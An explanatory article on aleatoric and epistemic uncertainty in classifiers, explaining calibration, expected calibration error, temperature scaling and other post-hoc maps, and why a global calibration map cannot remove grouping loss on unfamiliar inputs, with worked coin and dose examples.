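# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine-learning predictions, and why global calibration can miss ignorance about individual inputs

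## Predicted probability, data noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even for someone who knows its true probability. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that probability itself. A weather model may give a 50 per cent chance of rain because days with exactly these measurements are wet half the time, or because its training data contained hardly any days like this one, and the forecast alone doesn't show which.

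Calibration, the usual check on predicted probabilities, compares them with outcomes on average over a dataset. Among days with a 50 per cent forecast of rain, for example, about half should be wet. A model can pass this check and still give poor probabilities for particular kinds of day, because overestimates for some kinds offset underestimates for others. Attempts to fix this include combining several models, recalibrating with a signal besides the model's output, proving guarantees for groups of inputs, and collecting several labels for the same input.

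### From an input to a probability

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its parameters come from training data, which consists of pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ of an input $x$ and its label $y$, the class someone recorded for it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the standard assumption that the pairs are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

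A neural network does not produce probabilities straight away. Its last layer outputs one real number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, one probability determines the other, and $q(x)$ will denote the predicted probability that $y=1$.

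Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the log loss. For one input, this loss is $-\ln q_y(x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is cat and 2.41 if it is fox.

The reason for this choice of loss lies in a second quantity, the true conditional probability $p^*(x)$: the frequency of the outcome among cases that share exactly the input $x$. Averaged over such cases, the log loss of a prediction $q$ is

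$$L(q)=-p^*\ln q-(1-p^*)\ln(1-q)$$

Its derivative is zero only at $q=p^*$, where it reaches its minimum. If $p^*(x)=0.7$, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.76 for a prediction of 0.9. The extra 0.15 comes from predicting the wrong probability. No model can reduce the expected loss below 0.61, because the input does not determine the outcome. The same holds for any number of classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the log loss is minimized in expectation only by the true conditional distribution.

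The phrase "in expectation" matters there because real training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples, and most inputs occur in those examples once or never. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) compares this with coin tossing. Many tosses of one coin give many outcomes for a single probability, which can then be estimated as a frequency. A classifier typically has at most one outcome per input, which in principle is not enough to estimate a probability, so it has to rely on outcomes from other inputs. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods do this openly, by assuming that the probability is constant within a region and counting the outcomes there. Neural networks do so less visibly, but $q(x)$ is still an extrapolation from other cases.

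The extrapolation sometimes fails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It assigned 83.14 per cent to "typewriter keyboard" for one and 87.63 per cent to "stone wall" for the other. One miss at 83 per cent proves little, since a prediction with a correct probability of 83 per cent is wrong about one time in six. Checking whether $q(x)$ was far from $p^*(x)$ for that photograph would require many outcomes for the same photograph, or an argument about similar ones.

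### Two coins

Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is fair and that a second has either two heads or two tails, which the gambler considers equally likely. For a single flip, the gambler should predict heads with 50 per cent probability for either coin. For the second coin, this is the average over the two possibilities, $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12$. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair to show what the single-flip probability leaves out. The predictions differ when the gambler has to predict two flips of the same coin together, because the probability of two heads is $\tfrac14$ for the fair coin and $\tfrac12$ for the second.

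| Coin | Heads on one flip | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the fair coin, $p^*$ is one half and the gambler knows it, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric and further flips will not reduce it. For the other coin, $p^*$ is either 0 or 1. The gambler's uncertainty about which value it has is entirely epistemic, and a single flip removes it.

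This difference doesn't matter in a single bet on a single flip. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidance on earthquake hazard, gives the example that a rational person should accept the same bet before a coin is flipped, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and after the flip while the coin is still covered, when the uncertainty is epistemic. The difference matters when there is something to learn and time to use it. Suppose the gambler wants as many heads as possible in ten flips and may choose a coin each time. The best plan is to start with the second coin, keep it after a head, and switch to the fair coin after a tail. This gives ten heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, so 7.25 overall, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

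The same point holds for probabilities other than 50 per cent. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss, independently of the other tosses. Another believes that the coin always lands the same way, and that there is a 2/3 chance it always lands heads. Both assign a probability of 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but the first agent assigns ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still assigns it 1 in 3.

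Most real cases fall somewhere between the two coins. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. That person also predicts one half. One observed head moves the prediction to 2/3 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, and long experience with the coin brings it close to the true bias, after which only aleatoric uncertainty remains. To express the state of knowledge at the start takes a second-order prediction: a distribution over the possible values of $p^*$, in place of one probability. Averaging that distribution down to a single number gives back the one half and loses the rest. (Several formulas then divide the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.)

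*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies the coin example to classification, using a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. An output of 0.5 for each may mean that people split evenly over the drawing, or that the network has had too little data and more training would make it strongly favor one animal. To predict the labels two people would give the same drawing, a conventional network multiplies its two single predictions, which amounts to treating every input as a coin of known bias.

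### Where the lack of knowledge comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty can come from sensor noise or from annotators who disagree about a picture. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs a little from the last, and taking more of them does not make any single reading less noisy.

Epistemic uncertainty has more varied sources. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the true probability $p^*$, the best approximation to it in a given class of models, and the model that training produces. The difference between the first and second is one source of error, and the difference between the second and third is another. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide these errors further and add changes in the data, for a total of five sources.

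The obvious cause of epistemic uncertainty is a shortage of data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in an estimate of a coin's bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. For a fair coin, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. A classifier's epistemic uncertainty about an input depends on how many training examples resemble that input, so the total number of examples can mislead. Valdenegro-Toro imagines a training set of 100 dogs and a single cat. A model trained on it does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and the remedy is more pictures of cats.

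More data will not help if no model in the class can represent the true relationship. If one class of points fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it, no straight line separates them, and a linear classifier trained on a million examples is as wrong as one trained on a thousand. Modern neural networks are flexible enough that Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat this error as practically absent, at least while the other assumptions hold. But Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network may be able to represent the right function and still miss it systematically, because training on finite data needs regularisation, which favours simpler functions. They illustrate this with an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. The regularised networks failed to recover the oscillations. Within one dataset,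 epistemic uncertainty can therefore be higher where there is less noise.

Training itself adds randomness because networks start from random weights and process the examples in random order. Jiménez and colleagues note that the resulting variation would persist even with infinite data. If two runs on the same data give one photograph probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, at least one of those probabilities differs from $p^*(x)$.

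The remaining source is unfamiliar inputs, which come from regions that the training data cover thinly or not at all. Valdenegro-Toro trains a model on points from a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Outside that interval the noise is no greater, but the model cannot predict the curve correctly because the data don't determine how it continues.

### How the terms reached machine learning

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms to the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose 1975 history of probability used them to distinguish probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief.

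Engineers who assessed rare disasters then adopted "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as names for two kinds of uncertainty. The usual reference is a 1996 paper by the risk analyst Stephen Hora. In the same year, the safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, treated the two kinds separately. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* records that one part covered the disruptions that might occur at the site over 10,000 years, and the other covered model inputs whose exact values were unknown.

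Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who mislabels it may overlook this dependence. The second coin is an example, since its first flip determines all the others. Engineers still use these terms. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds often occur together. In their example, the wind load on a building is random, but engineers learn its statistics from limited records, so there is also epistemic uncertainty in how they describe the randomness.

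The terms spread in deep learning after Kendall and Gal published *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* in 2017. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data would remove. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for distant objects. They also argued that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot be used to identify inputs from outside the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey later became the field's standard reference.

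According to Gruber and colleagues, the knowledge Hora had in mind included expert judgement, further variables and the right type of model. Deep-learning researchers tended to consider only uncertainty about the parameters, because they assumed that a large network could fit anything. Gruber and colleagues reject this narrower view because it presumes that the inputs contain every relevant feature, measured without error. Researchers still disagree about the definitions. A blog post, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, finds that some directly contradict each other, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. For a fixed input $x$, though, the question of how far $q(x)$ is from $p^*(x)$ has a definite meaning.

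### Calibration and its usual measure

Since $p^*(x)$ is out of reach for most single inputs, practitioners check something weaker. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the prediction $q$, the outcome occurs a fraction $q$ of the time:

$$P\big(Y=1 \mid q(X)=q\big)=q \quad\text{for every } q$$

With more than two classes, the common definition of calibration uses only the class to which the model gives the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence, and the model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In an example from Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right.

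Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so a test on finite data has to sort predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues take from work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

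Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For example, a hypothetical ten-class model might make 1,000 test predictions, grouped into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 34 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
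| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. The model is slightly underconfident in the bottom bin, and the absolute value in the formula stops the two gaps from cancelling. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within a bin. If the model were right 70 per cent of the time on half of the inputs in the middle bin and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, the row would look the same.

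Suppose 2,000 different coins are flipped once each. 1,000 are fair, and the others come from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The input is a serial number that identifies the coin. About 1,000 flips will land heads, so a model that predicts 0.5 every time is calibrated and its ECE is close to zero. Its prediction equals the true probability of heads, $p^*(x)$, for the fair coins, but is off by 0.5 for every coin from the bag, the largest possible error for a prediction of 0.5.

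## What a single calibration map can and cannot correct

Practitioners usually repair a miscalibrated model without retraining it. They run it on a calibration set (labelled data not used in training), compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a function that converts scores into better confidence values. This is a global calibration map because the same function applies to every input. Such maps are good at reducing the error that ECE measures, but they cannot help a model that predicts 0.5 for both fair and trick coins, because its ECE is already close to zero.

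### Fitting a map

Demand for these maps grew as networks got larger. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9 per cent for LeNet, a small, older network, and 16.5 per cent for a more accurate ResNet with 110 layers. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the log loss by raising the network's confidence in those examples. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent during this phase, while the log loss on test data rose.

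Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines, handles two classes. The model gives each input a logit $z$, and the map turns it into

$$g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that minimise the log loss on the calibration set. The network itself stays as it was. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sum_i (g(z_i)-y_i)=0$, so the average confidence on the calibration set equals the observed frequency of the outcome. But the curve always has the same S shape, and if the true relation between logit and frequency has a different one, the fit will be off at some scores.

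Isotonic regression doesn't assume a fixed shape and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower confidence. It picks a function that meets this requirement with the smallest squared error on the calibration set, which produces a step function. Suppose five calibration examples have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. A function that never falls can't go from 1 at a score of 0.4 to 0 at 0.5, so the best fit gives both scores the value ½, the observed frequency of the pair. It gives 0 to the lowest score and 1 to the two highest. Two examples are far too few to justify certainty, and the method needs much more data than Platt scaling. With enough data, it can follow any rising curve.

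Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax, and it works for any number of classes. With $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used such a parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They prove that finding $T$ is easy, because the log loss on the calibration set is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum if the model makes at least one mistake there. At the minimum, the average log loss equals the average we would expect if the rescaled probabilities were correct. If the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the fit pushes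 $T$ towards zero and every confidence towards 100 per cent. This is a hazard with small calibration sets, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of $T$ below 1 as one remedy.

Guo and colleagues compared these methods with several others, including matrix scaling, in which each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. These are some of their results, as ECE in per cent:

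| Data and network | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.77 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| 20 News articles, averaging network | 8.02 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 9.10 |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

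Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters. For CIFAR-100 it has 10,100, but the calibration set had only 5,000 images. On the Reuters articles the model was already well calibrated, and none of the methods shown helped. On the other datasets, temperature scaling removed most of the error by adjusting a single number, which surprised Guo and colleagues. Temperature scaling has since become an option in the widely used software library scikit-learn, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it "the simplest and most effective" method for recalibrating a trained model.

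All of these methods are meant to give predictions that are correct on average for data like the calibration set. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

### Equal scores, equal confidence

Let $s$ be the score of an input and $g$ the map. The score is the only thing that enters the map, so two inputs with the same score get the same confidence $g(s)$, however much they differ otherwise. Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome in question occurs and 0 if it does not, and let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of that outcome. With many classes, the outcome is usually that the model's top class is correct. Among all inputs with score $s$, the expected squared error of a confidence $g$ is

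$$E\big[(g-Y)^2\mid s\big]=E\big[(g-p^*(X))^2\mid s\big]+E\big[p^*(X)(1-p^*(X))\mid s\big]$$

The last term is noise and does not depend on $g$. The other term has the derivative $2\big(g-E[p^*(X)\mid s]\big)$, which is zero at

$$c(s)=E\big[p^*(X)\mid s\big]$$

The best confidence for the group is therefore the mean of its true probabilities, and this is also true under log loss. More calibration data will bring $g(s)$ closer to this mean, but not necessarily closer to the true probability of any particular input in the group.

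*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) states the same fact about calibrated predictors in general, which output an average of the true probabilities over inputs they do not distinguish.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 inputs a score of 0.90. Of these, 900 are familiar, and the model is right on 95 per cent of them. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and it is right on 45 per cent.

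| Inputs | Number | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Confidence | Error of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 points too low |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 45 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |

A calibration map fitted on these data leaves the confidence of 0.90 unchanged, because 900 of the 1,000 predictions are right. Anyone who relies on it for an unfamiliar input will expect twice the accuracy that the model has on such inputs.

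If the mix of inputs changes, the map's output also becomes wrong on average. Suppose half the inputs in use are unfamiliar. Accuracy at this score is then $\tfrac12\cdot0.95+\tfrac12\cdot0.45=0.70$, while the map continues to output 0.90. Refitting the map on the new mix would change its output to 0.70, which is right on average but 25 points too low for the familiar inputs and 25 points too high for the unfamiliar ones.

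A model can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. If 30 per cent of days are wet, a forecast of 30 per cent for every day puts all days into one group, whose mean true probability is $E[p^*(X)]=P(Y=1)=0.3$. The same is true of any model that always predicts the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, so its calibration map would be the identity.

The constant forecast is plainly poor, but even a calibrated classifier with the highest possible accuracy can give wrong probabilities for individual inputs, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) show by construction in *Beyond Calibration*. Take a two-class problem and a group of inputs with a score of 0.7, half of which have a true probability of 0.55 and half of 0.85. Choosing the positive class is the best decision for all of them, so no classifier could be more accurate on this group, and the score is calibrated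 because the two halves average 0.7. Yet it is wrong by 0.15 on every input. In their more extreme medical example, a calibrated model gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 60 per cent, but some of them could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer and the rest to one in which 20 per cent do.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also collected published statements that equate calibrated scores with true probabilities, including one from a 2013 textbook on predictive modelling and another from an encyclopedia entry by Peter Flach. Flach's statement is surprising because he and Meelis Kull had published the formula that distinguishes the two a year earlier.

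### Three parts of the squared error

In that earlier work, Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split a model's expected loss into three parts. For squared error the derivation is short. Let $q$ be the model's prediction for an input, $p^*$ the true probability, and $c$ the mean of $p^*$ over all inputs that receive the prediction $q$. Then

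$$q-Y=(q-c)+(c-p^*)+(p^*-Y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero. For a fixed input, $q$, $c$ and $p^*$ are constants and $Y$ has mean $p^*$, which removes both products that contain $p^*-Y$. For a fixed prediction, $q$ and $c$ are constants and $p^*$ has mean $c$, which removes the product of $q-c$ and $c-p^*$. What remains is

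$$E[(q-Y)^2]=\underbrace{E[(q-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{E[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{E[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

A perfect map removes only the calibration loss. Grouping loss is the error that remains in a calibrated model because inputs with different true probabilities receive the same prediction. For squared error, it is the variance of $p^*$ among inputs that share a prediction, averaged over these groups. The irreducible loss comes from noise in the outcomes. Kull and Flach call the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss epistemic and the irreducible loss aleatoric. They prove the same split for the log loss and every other loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities.

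For the 1,000 inputs with a score of 0.90, the calibration loss is zero. If the 900 familiar inputs each have a true probability of 0.95 and the 100 unfamiliar ones 0.45, the grouping loss is $0.9\cdot0.05^2+0.1\cdot0.45^2=0.0225$ and the irreducible loss is 0.0675, for a total of 0.09. The grouping loss is a quarter of the squared error, and 90% of it comes from the unfamiliar inputs. It is avoidable in principle, but no calibration map can remove it. For the model that predicts 0.5 for 1,000 fair coins and 1,000 trick coins, the total is 0.25, split equally between grouping loss and irreducible loss.

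Kull and Flach's example has eight cases and two models. Both models give a probability of 0.9 to the same four cases, three of which turn out positive. For the other four, two of which turn out positive, the first model gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.4. Kull and Flach add up the squared errors for both classes, which gives an average loss of 0.50 for the first model and 0.47 for the second. Perfect calibration changes 0.9 to 0.75 and both 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5. Both models then have a loss of about 0.44, so they differed only in calibration loss. Of the loss that remains, 0.375 is irreducible and about 0.06 is grouping loss, which arises because two of the cases that now receive 0.75 are certain to be positive and the other two are positive with a probability of one half.

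Recalibration can't reduce this remainder. If a map turns the score $s$ into a new score $g(s)$, then, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove,

$$\text{grouping loss after}=\text{grouping loss before}+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(c(s)\mid g(s))\big]$$

The added term is never negative. It is zero if the map is exact or gives different scores different outputs. It is positive if the map gives the same output to scores whose groups have different mean probabilities, as a flat step of isotonic regression can. The total error may still fall, because the map also removes calibration loss.

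### Which inputs can change places

Many uses of confidence depend only on how it ranks inputs. For example, a clinic might ask a doctor to review the 100 predictions with the lowest confidence. If confidence is a single score and the map is monotone, meaning that a higher score never gets a lower output, recalibration cannot reverse the order of two inputs. Platt scaling with a positive $a$ preserves the order exactly, and isotonic regression at most creates ties. So the doctor sees the same cases, apart from ties. A monotone map also cannot rank the 100 unfamiliar inputs ahead of the other 900 that share their score of 0.90, because it gives all 1,000 the same output.

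Temperature scaling is monotone in this sense when there are two classes. With three or more, the top probability depends on all the logits, and the order of inputs can change:

| Logits of the input | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −10 | 0.731 | 0.621 |
| 1.7, 0, 0 | 0.732 | 0.539 |

At $T=1$ the two inputs have almost the same top-class probability, with the input in the lower row slightly ahead. At $T=2$ it is 8 points behind, because its top class has two rivals with a logit of 0 and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. The input in the upper row has only one serious rival, since a logit of −10 contributes almost nothing at either temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of predictions, in the sense that the top class within one input stays the same. This is true,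 and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, but it uses only the logits, so two inputs with identical logits have identical confidence at every temperature. The argument about equal scores also applies here, with the whole vector of logits as the score.

This limit also applies to more flexible maps. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, object that temperature scaling transforms all predictions in the same way. They instead compute a separate temperature for each prediction, using a small neural network whose input is the ten largest logits. For the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-100, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 13.0 to 3.6 per cent, and their method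 lowered it to 0.8. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling raised the ECE from 3.0 to 5.9 per cent, while their method lowered it to 1.4. Their method can also assign different confidences to inputs that have the same top probability but different lower-ranked logits. But because the temperature is a function of the logits, a familiar and an unfamiliar input with the same logits still get the same calibrated confidence. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the logits, such as distance from the training data.

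A single temperature is also limited by its form. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study data in which some inputs could belong to either of two classes. They assume that the network is very confident on every training example and that its logits change little near each one. High confidence is a realistic assumption, because in a network they trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the top logit averaged 14.6 on the training data and the runner-up 0.4. Where two classes overlap, the right prediction may be one half for each, but the network assigns nearly all the probability to the class of a nearby training example. Raising the temperature spreads the excess over all $k$ classes, and in the limit each gets $1/k$. Chidambaram and Ge prove that even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities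 leaves a large error, and that with many classes the result is no better than random guessing. They measure error as distance from the true probabilities, which is a stricter standard than ECE. Their remedy is Mixup, which trains the network on blends of examples and their labels.

### Estimating the grouping loss of real networks

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes $p^*(x)$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They group predictions with similar confidence into bins, divide the inputs in each bin into regions, and compare accuracy between the regions. If a bin has an average accuracy of 70 per cent, with 60 per cent in one half and 80 per cent in the other, the variance of the true probabilities in it is at least $0.1^2=0.01$. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses differences within each half.

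The regions come from a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on a single feature. The features are the activations of the network's penultimate layer, which feeds the logits. A tree fitted to find differences in accuracy will find some by chance, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit it on half of the data and compute the accuracies on the other half.

The raw estimate needs two corrections. First, small samples make regions look more different than they are. With 30 inputs in each half of the bin, 18 and 24 of them correct, correcting for this reduces the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.0067. Second, inputs in the same bin differ slightly in confidence, which explains some of the variation in accuracy. For a calibrated model and 15 bins of equal width, this effect is at most $1/900$. In simulations with known probabilities, the corrected estimate was close to the true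 grouping loss once the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. One test collection, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 pictures of 200 of the same classes in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. They also tested BART, a language model, on questions from Yahoo Answers. BART had been fine-tuned on five topics and had to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, which could be one of those five or one of five others. The table gives squared-error losses before and after isotonic regression.

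| Model and test data | Accuracy (%) | Calibration loss, before → after | Lower bound on grouping loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8 | 0.029 → 0.000 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4 | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0 | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-R | 20.4 | 0.057 → 0.000 | 0.010 → 0.009 |
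| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6 | 0.063 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.1 | 0.015 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| BART, topics from fine-tuning | 88.2 | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1 | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

Isotonic regression removed practically all the calibration loss but barely changed the grouping loss, as the formula for recalibration predicts. Some of the remaining errors are large. ConvNeXt Large has a grouping loss of 0.060, so its recalibrated confidence differs from the true probability by at least 24 percentage points in root mean square. For comparison, the grouping loss in the 1,000-input example was 0.0225.

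Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted the map on half of the test collection, so it had the right averages for paintings and tattoos, and a mismatch between calibration and test data cannot explain the remaining errors in confidence. They looked at the images in each region, and the regions seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was and what form it took. At equal confidence, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos. The decision tree found these regions using the networks' penultimate layers, so the networks contained information that could have improved their confidence but did not reach the final probability.

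On ordinary ImageNet photographs, by contrast, the estimated lower bounds on grouping loss after recalibration lay between −0.001 and 0.002 for the 27 networks in the comparison. (Negative values can occur because of the corrections.) BART likewise showed no grouping loss on the topics it had trained on. A lower bound near zero can't prove that grouping loss is absent, since a tree may miss the regions where the errors lie, and Johnson and colleagues note that an upper bound is hard to get. Opposite errors may also cancel within a region, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect happened in a test that mixed different corruptions. For ResNet-152, the bound was 0.020 when all the photographs had artificial snow but only 0.002 when each had one of 19 corruptions at random. Still, the same method found large errors on ImageNet-R, so its near-zero estimates on familiar photographs are decent evidence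 that a global map leaves little error there.

### When a global map is enough

The argument against global maps depends on inputs with different true probabilities receiving the same score. If the score is already lower for unfamiliar inputs, a global map can work well. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the example have a score of 0.60 and the 900 familiar ones still have a score of 0.90. A map fitted on these data will turn 0.90 into 0.95 and 0.60 into 0.45, which matches the accuracy of each group. The map also remains correct when the mix changes. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70.

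The calibration set must contain enough low-scoring inputs to show how accurate the model is at those scores. Without them, isotonic regression has no data at a score of 0.60, and temperature scaling applies the temperature that fits the familiar inputs. The relation between score and accuracy must also be the same in use as in the calibration set. If unfamiliar inputs score 0.90, the map will raise their confidence to 0.95.

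## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs: causes and test results

A global calibration map can handle unfamiliar inputs only if the model gives them lower scores than familiar ones, which depends on how the model extrapolates. Training determines the model's outputs near the training data, but farther away they depend on its mathematical form, and some common forms produce high confidence there.

### A straight line beyond the data

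Take a model with one numerical input $x$ and two classes, whose logit is $2x$. It gives the positive class a probability of

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

Suppose all training and calibration data lie between $-2$ and $2$, and the formula is exactly right in that range. The model then has no calibration or grouping loss there, and temperature scaling with enough data leaves it unchanged ($T=1$).

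The input might be a drug dose, rescaled so that the average is 0, and the outcome might be recovery. At $x=10$, the logit is 20 and the model predicts recovery with a probability of 0.999999998, although every patient in the data took a dose between $-2$ and $2$. The true recovery rate might level off at 98 per cent, or a dose as large as 10 might be fatal, and the data fit both possibilities equally well.

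A higher temperature does little about this:

| Input | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.510 |
| $x=2$ | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.520 |
| $x=10$ | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 | 0.601 |
| $x=100$ | above 0.999999999 | above 0.999999999 | 0.983 |

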